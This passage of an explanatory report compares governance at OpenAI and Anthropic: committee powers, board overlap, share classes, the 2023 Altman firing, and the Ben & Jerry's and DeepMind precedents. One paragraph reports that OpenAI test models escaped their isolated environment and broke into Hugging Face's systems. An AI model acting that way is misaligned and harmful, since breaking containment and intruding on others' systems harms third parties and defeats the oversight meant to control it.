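The directors could still approve the release. Benefits to users are part of the mission, and arguably so is anything that keeps OpenAI ahead. A director who accepts the Charter's case for staying at the leading edge can treat revenue as a means of serving humanity. The rule stops directors from openly trading safety for returns, but not from sincerely believing that the same decision serves both.

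**Halting a release (paragraphs 9 to 11).** The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. It can require safeguards or stop a release even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework would allow the release. This power is unusually strong because the committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. The committee's chair can't be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all of that company's board meetings and see the information its directors regularly receive.

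**Reporting and notice (paragraphs 17 to 19).** OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, a stricter requirement than Delaware's default for PBCs. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut to its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

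The attorney general can use those 21 days to object, but has no veto. To stop a deal, the attorney general would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The notice must contain all the material facts, so OpenAI can't start the 21-day period with a vague letter. The Foundation pays for any outside experts who review the notice.

OpenAI also agreed to keep publishing its Charter, including the promise to assist a rival that is close to building AGI. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office described the Charter as "one of the key concessions". Not For Private Gain points out, however, that the promise isn't in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, and argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

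### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board. As a Foundation director, Altman helps choose the board that supervises him as chief executive.

OpenAI's *Our structure* defends shared directors on the grounds that they avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This defense has some merit. Directors who attend only the nonprofit's meetings may know too little about the business to supervise it, and in 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had already dismissed Altman and then lost the fight that followed. Under the mission-only rule, shared directors also have the same instructions in both roles when an issue concerns safety.

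But someone has to decide what counts as a safety issue. A release decision clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a contract with the Pentagon or a lobbying campaign against a safety bill does. If the directors treat one of these as ordinary business, they can weigh it against profit, and the only people who could overrule them on the Foundation's behalf are mostly the same directors.

Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain argues that if most directors are loyal to the company first, the Foundation's special powers mainly protect those directors from big shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defense against a takeover by Musk.

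Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the deal, lists some of them:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that is an OpenAI partner.
- Adam D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. Altman owns part of it too.

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that two chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), both companies are significant OpenAI customers.

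None of this proves that anyone made a bad decision, and experienced executives tend to have connections. The problem is that OpenAI Group's own board decides which of its members are independent. OpenAI describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent but hasn't published the standard it uses.

OpenAI had promised to add, within a year, a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, some weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. Christiano joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. He kept his government post but, in that role, will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

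Christiano is unlikely to approve the company's decisions without question. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk that people will catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Even with his appointment, only two members of the nonprofit's board don't also sit on the company's board, too few to outvote the nine who do on who runs OpenAI Group.

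### Documents the public can't see

Outsiders can only partly follow Christiano's advice because several of the most important documents are unpublished. They include the Foundation board's 2024 resolution defining the SSC's powers, the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and the agreement on what staff and resources OpenAI Group must provide to the Foundation.

The memorandum entitles California's attorney general to a copy of the approval contract and any material amendment, but reporters, researchers and shareholders have to trust that the contract matches the public description. When CalMatters asked OpenAI for more details about how it would protect the Foundation's independence, the company didn't respond.

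OpenAI may have good reasons to keep its security procedures secret, but it could publish a definition of "safety and security" and the number of people who work for the SSC without helping an attacker or a competitor.

### What the warrant rewards

A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years is growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this target gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution and might influence the SSC's decisions about releases.

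OpenAI explains that the share price at the end of the 15 years determines how many shares the Foundation receives. Reaching the target in year five therefore earns the Foundation nothing extra, and an accident that ruined the company in year eight would make the warrant worthless. This answers much of the objection about speed.

It doesn't answer a related objection, that the warrant can give the Foundation a financial reason to prefer riskier plans. Suppose OpenAI can choose between a careful plan that is certain to raise the share price ninefold and a gamble with equal chances of a sixteenfold or a twofold rise. Both average ninefold, so the Foundation's ordinary shares are worth the same on average either way. But the warrant pays nothing under the careful plan and pays well if the gamble succeeds.

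The Foundation's directors aren't supposed to consider its financial interests when safety is involved, because the mission-only rule excludes shareholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a shareholder. The money would also go to charity, not to the directors. Still, people who run a charity can become attached to what they could do with another hundred billion dollars.

### Has the committee ever used its power?

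OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee appears to have delayed some models, though the evidence is thin. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as describing "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had at other times asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed models. He reported no pushback.

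This sworn testimony, from the person best placed to know, shows that the committee is more than a formality. But Kolter gave no dates or reasons, and the requests for delay he described met no resistance. There is no public case in which the SSC ordered a halt against the wishes of Altman or OpenAI Group's board, so nobody outside knows what would happen if it did.

The committee has also changed since its early days. When OpenAI announced that Kolter was joining it in 2024, Altman was a member too.

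In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. A power to halt releases could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The SSC's remit also covers development, so it could have demanded safeguards if it knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but not whether it knew about those warnings.

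Not For Private Gain cites the incident when it rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The incident is weak evidence for this, because a serious safety failure shows that someone made bad decisions, but not that directors put profit ahead of the mission.

The coalition's claim about staffing is better supported. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that anyone works for it full-time. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". In August 2026 the Foundation was advertising jobs with "much of the organization still left to build".

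Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC lacks staff, it is probably because the Foundation has not asked for them rather than because OpenAI Group has refused.

The annual mission report would be an obvious place to explain all this. OpenAI had published none by early September 2026. At that time, Not For Private Gain expected the first by late October, but it is unclear whether one has appeared since. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no calendar date, and it lets OpenAI decide how much to reveal about the SSC.

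### Shareholders and the planned public offering

Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove OpenAI Group's directors without the Foundation's agreement. They can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, currently three of nine directors, and only the Foundation can appoint replacements. OpenAI doesn't mention the shareholders' right to remove directors in its public description of the structure.

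For now it would be very hard to use. If the Foundation owns a fraction f of the voting shares and opposes a removal, the share of all other votes needed to win is:

(2/3) ÷ (1 − f)

While the Foundation holds 26%, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favor removal. Microsoft held roughly 27% at closing, so removal would also need Microsoft's support. The required share of the remaining votes falls as OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage shrinks. It would be 83% if the Foundation held 20%, and 74% if it held 10%.

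That makes a stock market listing important. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for one. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company was then valued at $852 billion and hadn't decided when to list, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Later reports suggested a listing in 2027 or sooner.

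The nonprofit's stake may already have been diluted. A 26% stake at that valuation would be worth about $222 billion, but Not For Private Gain put the stake's value at almost $200 billion in September.

Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors, because cutting its Class N rights requires the Foundation's approval and notice to the attorney general. Investors can fairly complain that they would supply most of the capital for a company whose directors they can't choose, and that those directors must disregard investors' returns on safety matters. They could still decline to buy shares or pay less for them, which would make it more expensive for OpenAI to raise money.

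## How does Anthropic's trust control the board?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, using a single share that carries no claim on profits. The trustees can't give orders to staff or stop a release themselves, so their influence depends mostly on the directors they pick. Since the company's public offering in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled the election of the other three directors.

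### Why Anthropic set up the trust

Anthropic explained its reasoning in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but people who never deal with it can't, even if its products endanger them. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and Anthropic expected AI to have exceptionally large ones.

Public benefit status lets directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no financial interest. The trustees would receive none of the $2 billion from releasing the risky model in the earlier example.

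Anthropic meant the trust for extreme events and didn't expect it to intervene in ordinary business. The trust could, for example, make sure that executives had reasons to test a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to release it before competitors do. Anthropic argued that safety and profit usually go together, because its safety researchers need to study the most capable models and revenue pays for those models. But directors can use that argument to defend almost any profitable decision as good for the mission, so the trustees have to notice when safety and profit conflict.

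Most trusts serve particular people, who can take negligent trustees to court. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which pursue an aim instead. The LTBT is one of these, and its aim is the same as Anthropic's. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They mention no such right for the public. If the trustees did nothing while the company took reckless risks, it would be up to the company and those shareholders to enforce the terms.

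### From one seat to four

Anthropic wrote a first version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its 2021 investment documents. The committee wasn't due to elect any directors until 2023, and in the meantime lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design.

In 2023 Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T shares, which carry the trust's powers. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, and would have a majority within four years. The slow start gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes. The company also thought that a young firm runs better with fewer people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as a firm's effects on society grow.

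The board later expanded to seven seats. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust gained the right in February 2026 to elect four of them.

The trust has not always used that right in full. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer. The trust then had three directors on the board:

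- Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix
- Chris Liddell, a former White House official
- Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis

Common shareholders had elected two other directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Investors holding preferred shares had elected the sixth, Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three that summer, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter. The trustees could have prevented such a tie by filling the empty seat.

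### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their colleagues by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

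The vacancy raises a question about independence. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and a rule against holding a financial stake while in office doesn't remove that reason. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee.

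Critics also question the trustees' expertise. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have backgrounds in AI safety, among other fields. Christiano, a former trustee, had such a background, but none of the current four made a career in AI safety. They may still be good at choosing directors, since that mostly takes judgment about people and institutions, but they would need expert advice to tell whether the company's safety tests are adequate.

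### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
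| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes the trust's directors | None |

The newest source of power is the Class F share, which Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The share belongs to a limited liability company whose seven members are the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also often calls a co-founder, isn't a member and has no say in how the share is voted.

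KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, quotes Anthropic as saying that it gave the founders this power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to Kahn, critics said before the offering that the trust and the founders' extra votes would together leave public shareholders little say over strategy.

### Three votes

Three examples show how the classes work together.

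In the first, the trustees want to elect a director to one of the trust's seats. Only Class T votes, so they win by one vote to none, even if every founder and public shareholder objects. Zinner notes, however, that one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement.

In the second, shareholders are filling one of the other three seats. The founders' single share carries 501 votes for every 499 carried by all the Class A shares combined, so a candidate the founders back wins even if every other shareholder votes against. Selling more Class A stock doesn't change this, because the founders' votes grow in proportion. If holders of only 80% of the Class A stock vote, the founders' share of the votes cast rises to about 56%.

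In the third, the founders can't reach a majority among themselves. Their share then follows the split among Class A votes. If 60% of those votes favor a candidate, the calculation is:

0.60 × 49.9% + 0.60 × 50.1% = 60%

The Class A holders therefore decide the result. This should be rare while all seven founders remain, because a yes-or-no vote among seven people always produces a majority unless someone abstains.

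Even then, the founders keep some influence through their own Class A shares. Lichtenberg estimates that they hold about 240 million each, or 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, but about a third of them belong to Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund and have no vote. The founders therefore hold at least 14% of the Class A votes, which could easily decide a close vote.

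### Where the trust and the founders can block each other

The trust's four directors can outvote the other three, so they could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. They couldn't remove him from the board, because his seat isn't one of the trust's four, and the founders could keep re-electing him.

Amending the certificate of incorporation generally requires both the board and the shareholders, so the founders can't start an amendment alone, and the trust's directors need the founders' support to complete one.

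The trust's majority on the board gives the mission only limited protection. If the founders wanted Anthropic to stop being a public benefit corporation, their three directors would have to persuade just one of the trust's four for the board to propose the change. The founders' 50.1% could then approve it under Delaware's default rule.

The trustees could replace the fourth director before the board voted, but only if they knew the vote was coming. Class T therefore also entitles them to advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

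Being notified of a decision does not give the trust a veto over it. The trust's directors can vote against important decisions, and only in this sense is the trust able to block them, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes. Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out.

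### Who checks the trustees

The trustees have considerable freedom, but Anthropic can influence whom they appoint. The 2023 terms required them to consult the company's directors and chief executive before choosing a new trustee. The final prospectus requires them to notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee in advance, and the committee can put a contested choice to an employee vote.

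Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that committee, which oversees the trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts any "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board, and this exemption allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

The employee vote at least keeps executives from settling a dispute alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees might resist a founder who had abandoned the mission, since many presumably joined because of it. But they also have a financial interest in the outcome, because the founders' company decides their pay and promotions, and many own stock that a long delay could make less valuable.

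### When the founders leave

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The 50.1% bloc then ends, and Class A holders elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

The board also splits into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms and one group up for election each year. With seven directors, each group would have two or three. Companies once used this arrangement widely to slow hostile takeovers. While the trust keeps its four seats, a buyer of Anthropic's stock could not elect a majority. If Class T no longer existed, the buyer would still have to win elections at two annual meetings to gain a majority.

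The founders may also influence what happens after they leave. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that each can name confidential, ranked successors. Secrecy might protect a successor from lobbying, but it also prevents investors and the public from judging the people who may inherit a share of the founders' control.

### From investors' kill switch to insiders' override

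Anthropic designed the trust as an experiment, so it included ways to change it. Morley and colleagues describe three:

1. The trustees and the shareholders could agree to an amendment.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

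The second route presumably had to close because a board elected by the trustees could otherwise have helped them expand their own powers.

The third was the controversial one. The lawyers called it a failsafe that protected shareholders against the trustees. Fortune (2026) called it a "kill switch" because investors could use it to end the trust's power. It required a supermajority that grew as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic's 2023 announcement gave no percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

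That criticism was fair at the time. Trustees who know that investors can abolish the trust have a reason to avoid confronting them, even if the investors never threaten to do so. But investors were putting billions of dollars into a company whose board they would soon not control, and without a failsafe they would have had no remedy against incompetent trustees.

The public offering changed who could use such a power. Class T has no expiry date. Public investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't form even a simple majority against the founders. Suppose that the old rule had survived and applied to the general vote. If changing the trust required a fraction *s* of all votes and the founders were in favor, they would need this share of the Class A votes:

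(*s* − 0.501) ÷ 0.499

They would need about half of the Class A votes to reach a 75% threshold and about 70% to reach an 85% threshold. No other shareholders could reach either threshold without the founders.

On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees now hold the override. This protects the trust much better against impatient investors. It offers less protection if the founders come to believe that the mission requires them to win a race, because they would then be seeking support from their own employees.

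Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It also planned for the possibility that someone outside the trust acquires Class T. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But those provisions give directors wide discretion, and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

### Money without votes, and votes without money

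Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering. All of it was Class N stock, which also carries no vote on general matters.

These companies can still put pressure on Anthropic through contracts. Anthropic had to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in longer-term commitments, nearly all for computing. It would still owe that money if its board delayed a model for safety reasons. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that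 any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic. Anthropic also had a cushion, since it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering after costs.

The founders are in the opposite position, because their votes don't depend on how much stock they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offering price of $83, that comes to about $16 billion per founder, or more than $110 billion in all. Class F lets them keep the pledge without losing control. An investor may reasonably worry, because founders who have given away most of their stock lose less when the price falls. But they also gain less from a reckless release, which is an advantage for the mission.

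Giving shares to charity doesn't always mean giving up their votes, either. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares make up about 5% of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Kahn reports that the fund will give to philanthropic organizations and may directly support people AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation.

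The fund is separate from the trust and has no general votes. OpenAI instead gave one nonprofit both control of the company and a stake that grows with the share price. Anthropic's trustees have no charitable fortune of their own to protect when they choose directors.

### Who can stop a dangerous release?

Anthropic's prospectus names no body with final authority over whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can order a halt to a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members as of the October filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. But the company hasn't publicly given the committee a comparable power.

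To stop a planned release they thought was too dangerous, the trustees would first need to learn about it. Their agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Once informed, the trustees could advise the chief executive and ask their directors to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new majority could order management to delay the release.

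That could take weeks, while a release can happen in a day. The trust is therefore better suited to preventing a pattern of recklessness than to stopping a particular model at the last moment. Directors who know that the trustees are watching may act earlier, as Anthropic hoped, but only if they expect the trustees to use their power.

Outsiders have had trouble judging whether to expect that, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for years. In early October 2026, loops called on the company to publish it along with a separate voting agreement, which might have committed the trust to voting in particular ways. The filing later that month revealed much more about the trustees' powers and the limits on them. Investors in earlier rounds could negotiate for information before investing, but the people the trust is meant to protect had to wait until Anthropic wanted to sell shares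 to the public.

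## What happened when mission guardians used their power?

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. Nobody has publicly reported Anthropic's trustees trying anything similar, so the OpenAI crisis is the main evidence of what happens when an AI developer's guardians confront its management.

A longer fight took place at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board tried in 2021 to end sales in Israeli settlements. The founders of DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for legal independence and never got it.

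### What OpenAI's board was allowed to do

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit still managed the for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that directors of such a nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purposes. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them for neglecting those duties.

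Investors in the subsidiary had accepted this. The notice they received, quoted by Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and placed the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and these three formed a majority.

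The board said publicly that it had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for directors to do their job, but it gave no examples.

### Five days in November

At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman by video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, had only a few minutes' notice.

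Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, pushed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. In sworn testimony from 2025, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalled Toner making this point. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

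On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier.

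On November 21 the board gave in. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft received the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### Why the staff's threat worked

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, and before the firing they were expecting to sell some of it to Thrive. The sale eventually closed in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose stake had been worth $1 million at the old price could therefore expect about $2.8 million. After the firing, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors began pulling out of such deals and considered valuing the equity at zero.

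Microsoft promised a position to every OpenAI employee, which removed most of the risk of unemployment that usually comes with resigning in protest. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft had a backup plan within 24 hours of Altman's firing. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had said months earlier that losing access to its servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work.

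Money doesn't explain everything, though. Sutskever, who in 2026 put his equity at about $7 billion, testified that he had not been worried about losing it, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He had more to lose than almost anyone and still voted to dismiss Altman. He later said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Employees who had heard no detailed reason for the firing could have signed the letter out of the same fear, or out of loyalty to Altman.

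### What the review and the trial added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond to the board's concerns.

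OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Bret Taylor, the new chair, as saying that the old directors acted in good faith and that their concerns were not about product safety. But Taylor joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the full report.

More evidence emerged in 2026 from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the board acted on a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not on a single cause. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Altman denied being dishonest.

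Murati's testimony may be the most useful, because she had reasons to criticize both sides. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she described Altman as sometimes deceptive and said he told different people opposite things. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

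The testimony makes it hard to dismiss the firing as a personal grudge, because people who worked closely with Altman shared the directors' main complaint. The testimony doesn't show that he had endangered anyone. On the evidence now public, the board had a serious concern and handled it badly.

### The Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual 11-member board on which it filled two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever had no contractual right to remove them.

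The contracts gave Unilever control of finance and operations, including the choice of chief executive. The board was responsible for the social mission, charitable giving and what the contracts called the "essential integrity" of the brand. It could block a use of the trademark, including a license, if a majority reasonably judged it inconsistent with the brand. But the staff worked for the chief executive Unilever chose, and the board had no control over the company's assets.

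Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in settlements in the territories Israel captured in 1967. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that these sales were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022.

The announcement also promised that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive Unilever had appointed to run Ben & Jerry's added that promise against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. Israeli law prohibits sellers from refusing customers because of where they live, so ending sales in the settlements probably meant leaving Israel entirely.

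Unilever's investors faced an immediate backlash. Several US states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period, according to Fried and Reiter. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

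Neither figure measures the effect of the boycott alone. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, and in early 2022 its shares fell after it tried to buy a consumer health business from the drug company GSK. The states' holdings, almost $1 billion by Gioino's count, were less than 1% of Unilever's value, and other investors could buy the shares they sold. The dispute certainly led to lawsuits and investigations and took up years of management time, but it is much less certain that it cost Unilever billions.

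The result was worse for the board's mission than doing nothing. In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to the Israeli business, including the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. He had previously needed Ben & Jerry's to renew his license, but now he could sell in Israel and the settlements indefinitely.

The directors sued. In a settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups and later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides then disputed those payments. An arbitrator upheld Unilever's refusal to fund the board's first choice of groups, and the directors filed another lawsuit in 2024.

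Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that disqualified three independent directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. By January 2026, only the company's two appointees remained on a board that was supposed to be independent of its owner. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

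### DeepMind never got its guardian

When DeepMind's founders sold the lab to Google in 2014, they tried to protect their mission by asking for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google agreed but never disclosed who sat on the board.

The founders then sought legal independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had proposed several arrangements, including a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. That spring, DeepMind's managers told staff that Google had ended the talks.

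DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because Google owned the lab and paid its bills. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's group wrote off £1.1 billion it had lent the lab. A nonprofit structure would have required Google to keep funding research it could no longer fully control.

In March 2019 Google tried a much weaker form of outside scrutiny, an eight-member council to advise it on AI ethics. The council was due to meet four times that year and had no power to block anything. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it met.

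### Do staff and partners defeat the mission?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and make it more profitable by behaving worse. Each shareholder considers the social harm only to the extent that their own decision affects the outcome.

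Suppose that a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling, and would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the choice were entirely theirs. If there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that their shares decide the outcome, the harm counts for:

$5,000 ÷ 100,000 = $0.05

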